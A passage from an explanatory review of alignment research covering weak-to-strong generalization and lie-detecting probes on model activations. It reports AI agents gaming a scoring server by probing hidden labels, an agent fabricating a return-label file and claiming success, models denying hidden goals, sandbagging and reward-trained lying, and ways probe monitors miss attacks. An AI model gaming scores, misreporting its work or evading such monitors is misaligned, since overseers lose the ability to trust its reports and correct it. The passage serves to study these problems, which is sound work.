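The method needs a way to keep the student from answering "yes" to everything with growing confidence. Burns and colleagues set $t$ in each batch so that exactly half of the student's answers rounded to "yes". That works when the researcher knows roughly how many answers should be "yes", but it doesn't extend easily to open-ended writing. The loss can also reinforce the student's own mistakes. When Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 to teach Qwen-14B, the loss raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.61 on science questions but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.11 on BoolQ, a set of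 reading questions. With the stronger teacher, the loss also helped on BoolQ (0.18 to 0.33). Lang and colleagues' own method uses the student's answer only where a separate classifier predicts that the student knows it. It did better on all three datasets they tried, though training the classifier requires correct labels from other tasks.

In preliminary tests at OpenAI, Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from several familiar remedies for noisy labels: stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA, weight averaging and a loss designed for label noise. Keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. They did not tune these methods thoroughly, so the failures are weak evidence against any one of them. Still, most such methods were designed for errors that look random, while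 a weak teacher's errors depend on the question.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

The simplest explanation for a student outperforming its teacher is that the student can't learn mistakes that have no pattern. Burns and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on a language model's activations. When they randomly flipped some of the correct labels, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. When they instead used a teacher that was about as accurate as the flipped labels, but whose every decision the student could reproduce, the student hardly improved on the teacher.

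The theory of misfit makes this precise. Let $f$ be the correct function and $g = f + e$ the teacher's, where $e$ is the teacher's error. Suppose that the student can represent $f$, and that training finds the function closest to $g$ among those it can represent. For a linear student this is a projection $P$, so the student learns

$$Pg = f + Pe$$

It keeps $Pe$, the part of the error that it can represent, and loses the rest. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

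$$\underbrace{\lVert e \rVert^2}_{\text{teacher's error}} = \underbrace{\lVert Pe \rVert^2}_{\text{student's error}} + \underbrace{\lVert g - Pg \rVert^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The student therefore improves on the teacher by exactly the amount they disagree. If the two parts of the error have lengths 3 and 4, the teacher's squared error is 25, the student's is 9, and the disagreement is 16. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result from squared error to differences between probability distributions. Under certain assumptions, the student then improves on the teacher by at least the amount they disagree.

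The student's whole improvement over its teacher comes from failing to fit the training labels, which a machine learning researcher would normally treat as a defect. A student that fits its teacher perfectly does no better than the teacher, which is also why training for too long is a risk according to the 2025 theory.

Disagreement can measure progress without correct labels, but only if the student can represent the correct answer. Li and Cai describe two cases with identical inputs, teachers and trained students, where only the unseen truth differs. Learning from a given teacher reduces the squared error by 3 in one case and increases it by 1 in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, but a modest number of correct labels can. For linear students choosing among $m$ teachers, the number of labels needed depends on at most $m-1$ unknown quantities, however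 large the student's representation is.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. Misfit alone doesn't explain these language-model results, because a large network can learn nearly any pattern of mistakes. The likely reason is that pretraining makes the correct concept easier to learn than the teacher's version.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this using students saved at different points in pretraining. The students were 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the teachers were one-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was to predict which answers people judged more helpful or harmless. Roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia learned nothing useful from the teacher. Later versions outperformed it, and then their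 performance levelled off. In the paper's mathematical model, the student's squared distance from the correct solution approaches a limit that includes the term $2\phi^2/\mu^2$, where $\phi$ bounds how far the teacher's errors distort the gradient and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss pushes the student towards the correct solution. A better teacher lowers this limit, but more training does not.

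Yao and colleagues also found that students did best where a simple linear classifier could already read the right answer from the pretrained model's activations ($R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data). This close relationship is not very surprising, since their students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen activations. OpenAI's earlier evidence is more informative. It shows that fine-tuning a model on a weak teacher's flawed labels made the correct concept easier to read from the model's activations. On a set of language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model's activations and 78% after the researchers had fine-tuned the model on the weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%.

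*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) shows how that could happen in a two-layer network. The student's pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature down to $s$ dimensions out of $d$, but has not found its direction. Training on the teacher's labels finds the direction in about $s^{3/2}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, however large $d$ is. With $s = 100$, that is on the order of a thousand steps, even if the input has a million dimensions. In the proof, however, the student does not locate the direction more accurately than the teacher did. The proof explains how weak labels can draw out an ability while leaving others intact, which is only part of how a student overtakes its teacher. Awano and Suzuki tested it only on synthetic data.

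### When the student copies the teacher's mistakes

Systematic errors are the main danger because the student can learn them. Burns and colleagues made several sets of equally accurate labels with the mistakes in different places. Students often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random, but they quickly learned the pattern when the mistakes were all on the longest questions. This is a spurious correlation, because length predicts the label but has nothing to do with the right answer. Human labellers who tend to prefer longer answers produce the same sort of pattern.

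In an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question that stated the teacher's opinion, so a student could match the teacher's labels just by reading that sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The students were as capable as before and the labels were no less accurate, but the students had found an easier way to fit the labels.

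A student can start copying its teacher's mistakes early in training. On the ChatGPT preference data, when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

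A simpler check is to compare how often the student agrees with the teacher to the teacher's accuracy, which can be estimated from a small labelled sample. Suppose the teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly 70%. If the student agrees on 85%, both are wrong on at least 15% of questions, so the student has copied at least half of the teacher's mistakes. In OpenAI's experiments, agreement under plain fine-tuning was consistently high and often well above the teacher's accuracy.

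Distribution shift can eliminate the benefit. In the standard experiment, the teacher labels data similar to its training data, but human supervisors of an advanced model can't count on that similarity. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its teacher.

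Their remedy again weighs several labellers against each other. The student first trains on examples where all the teachers agree. Training then alternates between updating the student and updating each teacher's weight. The best teacher usually ended up with the most weight, even though the method wasn't given information about which teacher was best. Jeon and colleagues report results more than 30% better than the alternatives on shifted data. But the first stage has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's method, because if all the teachers share a mistake, the student will learn it at the start of training.

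Even perfect labels on easy cases don't ensure that a model will do well on hard ones. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Anthropic's automated study

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a team of AI agents. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The models' main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

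To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training the student on all the teacher's labels, training it only on the teacher's confident labels, drawing answers out of it without labels, and training it to write critiques that help the teacher judge. They also tried a carefully written prompt. Their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data, and they shared findings and code. They could not see the correct labels, but could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. After five more days and 800 agent-hours in total, their best score was 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without separate starting directions soon converged on similar ideas and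 reached almost three times the human score.

One of their better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, is recognizably a descendant of Dawid and Skene's. It treats the untrained student's preference between two answers as a second opinion, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, and uses those estimates to combine the teacher's and student's opinions into a probability for each label. It trains the student on those probabilities, revises the estimates using the student's predictions, and repeats. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, rewards the student for giving the same verdict when the order of the two answers is reversed.

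The comparison with the human researchers favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, and they were tuning published methods. The agents spent 800 hours looking for new methods and already had the human results. They could also submit as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect turned the test set into a validation set. The 0.97 therefore probably overstates how well the method works on new data.

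The agents also tried to game the score, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code against tests instead of judging it. They also worked out which model had written each solution and which of those models tended to be right.
- Some tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
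- Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. The tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked on separate test sets that the researchers had built to be different. This is more worrying for ordinary research practice, because a shifted test set is a standard way to catch such shortcuts.

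Better evidence comes from testing the finished methods on tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The researchers allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline on code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code. It relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

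Finally, Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this tested the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that, but the research post identifies it as the descendant of Dawid and Skene's method, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. Nobody reported testing the record-setting method at scale, so the trial doesn't show that it fails at scale.

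The method needs the untrained student to have a clear preference between two answers. It failed on the production data because Claude Sonnet 4's preferences were too faint to correct the teacher's labels, at least when the researchers asked it to choose A or B in a single token. They suspect that letting the model reason first would have drawn out clearer preferences. A researcher with a promising small-scale result can cheaply check for this sort of problem before a full training run by identifying the signal the method depends on and measuring it in the larger model.

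Small experiments can also underestimate a method. Wen and colleagues tried ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt. These mostly failed with their small models, but they think the ideas might work with more capable ones. A high PGR on one pair of models is therefore good evidence about that pair and a reason to try the method on other pairs, but it is weak evidence of how the method would rank against its rivals at a different scale.

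### Whether people make the same kind of mistakes

The main objection to this approach is that people's errors may differ in kind from a small model's. Large models learn from text that is full of human misconceptions but contains almost no examples of a small classifier's mistakes. A future model may therefore easily predict what its supervisors would say, including their mistakes, and that prediction would fit their labels better than the truth does. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) lists this as an important difference between the experiment and the real problem, one that could make generalization harder in future.

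The finding that larger students copy fewer of their teacher's mistakes does little to answer the objection, because it shows that large models are bad at imitating small ones, which is already part of the objection. The experiment in which students could read the teacher's opinion is closer to the feared situation, and there almost all of the benefit disappeared. That experiment exaggerates the problem, though, since no real model will find its supervisors' verdict printed beside every question. People's mistakes are presumably easier to imitate than a small model's but harder than a printed verdict. How easy may well vary by task, since a popular myth is easier to predict than a tired reviewer's slips.

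A related worry is that the large models' pretraining text already included examples of human-level performance on these tasks, which may make that ability easier to draw out than a superhuman one would be. In partial reply, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach models that had been pretrained on images without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of test images and the better student on 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%, so PGR was about 0.4. This makes it less likely that pretraining text explains all of the results, although recognizing objects in photographs is still something people do well.

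Burns and colleagues answer the larger objection by saying that researchers can keep making the experiment more realistic, for instance by having children of about nine supervise today's best models. Adults without specialist training could also be the supervisors. A researcher could collect their answers to questions that experts have settled, train one student model on those answers and another on labels from an equally accurate small model, and count how often each student repeats its teacher's mistakes. If the student trained on human answers repeats far more of them, PGR figures from small-model teachers are too optimistic for that task.

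## Detecting dishonesty with probes on a model's activations

When people can't judge a model's answer, they may still be able to find out whether the model treats the answer as false. One way is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's activations as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) traces the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced it in 2016 as a diagnostic for a network's intermediate layers. For example, if a probe on layer 5 can't tell nouns from verbs but one on layer 10 can, the layers in between have made the distinction easier to read.

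Researchers who use a probe to diagnose a network already know the right labels and want to learn about the network. A probe used as a lie detector has to produce the labels itself, for transcripts nobody has checked and for kinds of lie nobody collected examples of in advance. This difference causes most of the problems with using probes in alignment.

### What counts as a lie

A false answer can be an honest mistake, so researchers need evidence of what the model believed. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence of belief. The context may establish the fact, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user it passed. The model may give one answer under neutral conditions and another under pressure, which is how the MASK benchmark establishes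 belief. Or the model's training may have required it to learn the fact, as when researchers fine-tune a model to pursue a secret goal.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a lie contextual if someone could catch it by reading the whole transcript, as with a lie about a failed test. They call a lie about a secret goal introspective. The transcript can't expose that kind of lie, because the same denial can be true from one model and false from another. Probes would be most useful for introspective falsehoods, but nearly all the training data is contextual because those falsehoods are much easier to collect. The definition also leaves out statements that are true but misleading, such as when a model lists the four tests it passed and omits the fifth, which it failed.

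### Fitting a probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect honest and dishonest transcripts that are as alike as possible in topic, length and wording.
2. Run the model on each transcript and save the activations at chosen layers and tokens.
3. Fit a logistic classifier to them.
4. Set a threshold using harmless conversations.
5. Test on kinds of deception that were not in the training data.

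For an activation vector $x$, the probe computes a score $s = w^\top x + b$ and turns it into a probability of dishonesty, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. With labels $y_i$ of 1 for dishonest and 0 for honest, training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log \sigma(s_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(s_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term discourages large weights. Training changes only $w$ and $b$, so a probe on activations of length 4,096 has 4,097 numbers to learn, and fitting it takes seconds once the activations are on disk. Running the probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

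No layer is best for every kind of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared probes about 20% and 66% of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The deeper probe did better when the model was pretending to be something it wasn't (an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.76), but much worse when the model gave wrong answers to questions set in a harmful context (0.31 against 0.64). AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random dishonest case above a random honest one, so 0.31 is worse than guessing. Picking the best layer on the test data inflates the result, so a researcher should choose it on validation data or average over several layers.

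A transcript has many tokens, so the researcher must also combine their scores into one. Averaging is simplest, but a short lie has little effect on the average of a long conversation. Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but makes false alarms more likely in long, harmless conversations.

Another option is to add a follow-up question about the model's answer, such as "Did you respond truthfully?" The researcher fills in "Yes" as the reply and records the probe's score, then does the same with "No". Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything about the conversation that raises both.

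Suppose the researcher has 10,000 harmless conversations and wants a false positive rate of 1%. They sort the probe's scores and set the threshold just below the hundredth highest. The harmless set should include conversations that the probe might mistake for harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, included innocent questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

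### How well probes detect lies

Early results were very good. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors trained linear probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them on strategic deception absent from the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

In the much larger FIBS study, published in October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, half of them containing knowing falsehoods. They made about three quarters of the transcripts by adding a follow-up question and an honest or dishonest reply to existing data. They tested the probes on agents in SHADE-Arena, where an agent uses tools to do an ordinary task while following secret instructions to complete a second task the user never asked for. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with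 0.977 for the best language model that read the transcript without the agent's private reasoning. In a second environment, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

The gap was wider at a strict threshold. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the unauthorized steps than a monitor running Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. But the researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so the result doesn't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would keep the false positive rate at 1%.

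The design rules out the simplest way the probes could have been detecting the secret instructions instead of the agent's conduct. It counts an agent's steps before the unauthorized task begins as harmless, even though the agent already has its instructions. A probe that reacted only to the instructions would have flagged those steps as well.

The best probes in the study were nonlinear, including a small transformer that combined activations across tokens and layers. On most of the larger models, averaging linear probes over several layers did nearly as well, but when the agent was Kimi K3, the averaged linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the best probes.

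Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested introspective falsehoods. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model both denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them had it. A probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995, which no one could do from the text alone. Across eight models with hidden goals, AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one.

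However, a much simpler method did equally well on this task. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying dishonesty. The median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Anyone whose API access includes token probabilities could try this method without access to the model's activations.

The probe can also miss a goal that is inactive. One model promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when its system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free customers. An auditor who tested the model only with free customers would therefore probably miss the goal. The researchers suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may in some sense believe it has no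 such goal.

### Why a high AUROC can still mean too many false alarms

*AgentDecept* (2026), also from October, shows how much depends on the threshold. Zhang, Yan and colleagues gave nine models everyday tasks with some pressure to misreport the results. In one task, agents had to forward a return label whose file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it under the original filename and reported success. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task.

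Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to detect such reports and tested them on transcripts from Gemini models. The probe for outright false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. They also tested a combined detector that covered omissions and evasive wording.

| False positive rate per turn | False statements caught | All three kinds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
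| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of lies caught against the false positive rate, from 0 to 100%. False positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the curve's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught no lies at false positive rates below 1% and every lie at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99, but it would be useless to a company that can only tolerate a false positive rate of 0.5%.

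The *AgentDecept* numbers are rough. The test had only 37 transcripts with false statements, so the 18.9% caught is seven transcripts. The false positive rate is per turn, while the share caught is per transcript, and transcripts averaged about 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 2% chance on each turn would give a harmless 16-turn transcript a 28% chance of at least one false alarm. The probes also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, as it processed transcripts that Gemini models had written. They could detect signs of deception in the text, but not what Gemini had computed when writing it.

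The problem is worse when lies are rare. Take an invented detector that catches 57% of dishonest conversations and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Out of one million conversations, 0.1% are dishonest:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 1,000 | 570 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 19,980 |

Of 20,550 flags, 570 are correct, or 2.8%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of conversations is dishonest, the detector catches a share $r$ of those and the false positive rate is $f$, then the share of flags that are correct is

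$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

This detector's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.057% for half of its flags to be correct. Even estimating a rate that low takes tens of thousands of harmless conversations.

The detector may still be worth running. A reviewer who checks flagged conversations finds a real case in about one of every 36, compared with one in 1,000 when choosing conversations at random. Automatically blocking users or shutting down agents because of a single flag would be a bad idea.

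### Probes in production for Gemini

Google DeepMind's approach uses a probe for the first screening and a language model for the doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues developed probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now running in Google's products. These probes detect misuse, not dishonesty, but the engineering problems are similar.

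The system combines a probe with a language model and sets two thresholds on the probe's score. It lets a request through if the score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and asks the language model if the score is in between. When the language model handled about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone. In a separate cost comparison, a combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

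A second check helps with rare lies too. Suppose a language model reviews the 20,550 flags in the invented example, keeps 90% of the correct ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the rest. About 713 flags remain, and 72% of them are correct. This assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes. If they share a weakness, as labellers who use the same outdated textbook do, the second detector helps much less.

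Kramár and colleagues also found that probes can miss harmful requests in long prompts. They trained probes on short prompts, partly because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on harmful requests hidden in hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The linear probe that averages scores across tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. If a request's 50 tokens each score 5 points higher than the surrounding code, they raise the average over 900,000 tokens by less than 0.0003.

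A probe at the opposite extreme, which relied on the highest-scoring tokens, was no better. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team's preferred probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

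### When a probe detects something else

A probe trained to separate honest from dishonest transcripts uses whatever differs between them, which may have little to do with honesty. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on true and false answers about geography that had an AUROC of 1.000 on science and history, and every other pairing of training and test subjects gave the same result. The lies in all three subjects followed the same template, however, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template rather than a general representation of lying. With only 12 facts in each subject, the perfect scores are also weak evidence of how often the probe would fail on a larger set.

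Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned pairs of models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained probes to tell their activations apart. The probes' AUROC was above 0.999 for all five architectures but fell to nearly 0.5 on paraphrases of the same questions. Probes could also detect whether a model had been fine-tuned at all, with an AUROC of at least about 0.99, whatever the training data contained. This is a concern for any experiment that compares an honest model with a separately trained dishonest one, but less of a concern for the hidden-goal tests in FIBS that compare true and false denials from the same model.

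A probe can also learn to recognize an instruction to lie instead of lying itself. Many training sets label responses as honest or dishonest according to the instruction, but models don't always obey. If a model lies in 5% of cases when told to be honest and in 60% when told to deceive, and the two instructions are equally common, the labels are right only $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 + 0.60) = 77.5\%$ of the time. Jayabahu tested for this confusion by inserting replies that made no claim, so that none could be a lie. Probes could still tell which instruction the model had received. Researchers can fix this by labeling each transcript according to what the model did.

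Even with good labels, a probe may not transfer to other kinds of lie. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets, but only 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on the target datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the information needed to detect the deception, but the first probe used the wrong direction.

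Yoo and Skapars partly fixed this without labels from the new datasets. They divided the activations into 100 principal components and used a language model to judge, from the examples at either end of each component, whether the contrast would make sense outside role-playing. Restricting a probe to the 19 best components raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

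A probe can transfer so badly that its ranking reverses. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on models that knew how to do something hazardous and falsely denied it. Logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.14, so they usually gave the lies lower scores than the honest answers. Probes trained on part of that dataset reached about 0.95. The ranking may reverse because these lies sound like cautious refusals, which resemble honest answers in the training data.

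Researchers disagree about whether more varied training data solves the problem. Moustafa and colleagues trained detectors on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the mixture was never the best training set. They doubt a single detector can cover every case. In the FIBS experiments, performance kept improving as the training set grew to about 153,000 transcripts. Moustafa and colleagues drew only 1,000 examples from their mixture, so both results could be right if variety helps only when the training set is large. Nobody has tested this by training detectors for the same model on both sets of lies at several sizes.

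### Deception learned through reward

Training can unintentionally make a probe fail by changing the activations it depends on. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and co-authors in which average AUROC on unfamiliar data fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probe. This drop does not necessarily mean that a model rewarded for deceiving learns to hide the truth or stops representing it.

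Jayabahu tested another explanation with a simple game. A prompt gave the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully if an ally asked and flip if a rival asked. Jayabahu then trained a probe to read the true bit from the activations.

Suppose the probe trains only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the answer the model should give are then always the same, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite. If the probe has learned the expected answer, it will rank almost every rival case the wrong way round. For the same scores,

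$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer.

Reinforcement learning taught Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals across three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 in every run. The activations therefore did contain the signal, and the first probe failed on rivals because it was trained only on conversations with allies.

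The second probe trained on about twice as many examples, so variety may not explain all of the gain. More importantly, the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe could still read the bit perfectly in the deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B, but that model lied because it was instructed to, and three attempts to teach a model the harder game through reward failed. Jayabahu claims only that a score below 0.5 doesn't prove the truth is missing from the model's activations, not that the failures other researchers reported have the same cause.

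The remedy also needs labelled examples of the model lying, and a developer who has never caught it lying won't have any. The developer can build artificial examples, but the probe then has to transfer from artificial lies to real ones.

The pattern of scores can nonetheless narrow down what went wrong, provided the researcher has enough labelled examples of the new deception to train a fresh probe:

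| Result on the new deception | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 for the old probe and the fresh one | A linear probe can't read the property at that layer and token | Try other layers, tokens or a nonlinear probe |
| Near 0.5 for the old probe, high for the fresh one | The old probe relied on features specific to its training data | Train on more varied lies |
| Far below 0.5 for the old probe | It tracks something that reverses, such as the expected answer | Add cases where truth and expected answer differ |
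| High even when the reply claims nothing | The probe detects the instruction to lie | Label by the model's actual behaviour |

### Checking what a probe has found

A probe's high accuracy alone doesn't show that the model represents honesty, because the probe may have learned the task on its own. Yoo and Skapars credit this criticism to Hewitt and Liang (2019). The risk is real because activation vectors are long. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels.

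Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task, in which the same probe has to learn arbitrary labels. To adapt it to lie detection, a researcher could give every topic a random label, train on some transcripts about each topic and test on others. If the probe predicts these labels almost as well as it predicts honesty, it can memorize topics, and its honesty score may come from memorization too. Keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the train-test split also helps. When Zolfaghari did this, AUROC fell by no more than 0.02, but the probes still failed on paraphrases, so the other controls are still necessary when a probe passes one.

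Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline shows whether the activations add information beyond the text. The simplest baseline is a classifier that counts words. If it can separate the honest transcripts from the dishonest ones, the wording alone reveals the labels. Two stronger baselines are a language model's judgment of the transcript and the probed model's own answer when asked if it lied. A probe that only matches these baselines may still be worth using, since the Gemini probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. But its score isn't evidence that it has found what the model believes.

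The most demanding check is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces the activation vector $x$ at some layer with $x + \alpha \hat w$ and lets the model continue. If the model uses that direction to decide whether to lie, adding it should change how often the model lies, while adding a random direction with the same $\alpha$ should not.

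Jayabahu's best probe failed this test. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma model along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the push was larger than a typical activation. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the ally-only probe's direction had more influence than the better probe's. On rounds where the bit was 1, pushing along it moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, compared with 37% to 52% for the better probe. Zolfaghari's test was inconclusive because pushes strong enough to change the answers also made the model less fluent.

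A probe used as a monitor can predict lies even if the activation pattern it detects doesn't cause them, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. The lack of a causal link matters more if someone claims to have found the model's belief, or hopes to make the model honest by editing its activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels for the property they detect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead tries to break activations into understandable features without any labels. In its simplest form it computes

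$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

and training minimizes $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, and the second keeps most features at zero. The vector $f$ is much longer than $x$, often with over 100,000 entries, but only a few are active at once. Researchers hoped that each entry would correspond to one concept, perhaps including deception. A probe that used only a few relevant features would then have less opportunity to exploit accidental patterns in its training data.

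In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that hope by training probes to detect harmful requests. They used about 4,000 prompts for training and tested the probes on other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on both. Probes using a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

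An ordinary probe also did worse when the team gave it the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ instead of $x$, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The SAEs did help expose flaws in the data, such as prompts in one set that ended in brackets. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

One of the DeepMind researchers argued that a complete and clean set of concepts should have done better. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed that even a perfect sparse autoencoder (SAE) would necessarily produce probes that generalize better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few concepts. The DeepMind researcher replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against SAEs, and that he had also lost confidence in them because of several other disappointing results.

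Marks sees more promise in cases where no labelled data can separate two explanations of a model's answers, such as that it reports what it thinks is right or that it reports what its user thinks is right. Jayabahu's ally-only probe has the same problem. A researcher who understood the features might remove the unwanted one by hand. Marks and his co-authors had removed gender this way when predicting people's occupations, though he concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well there.

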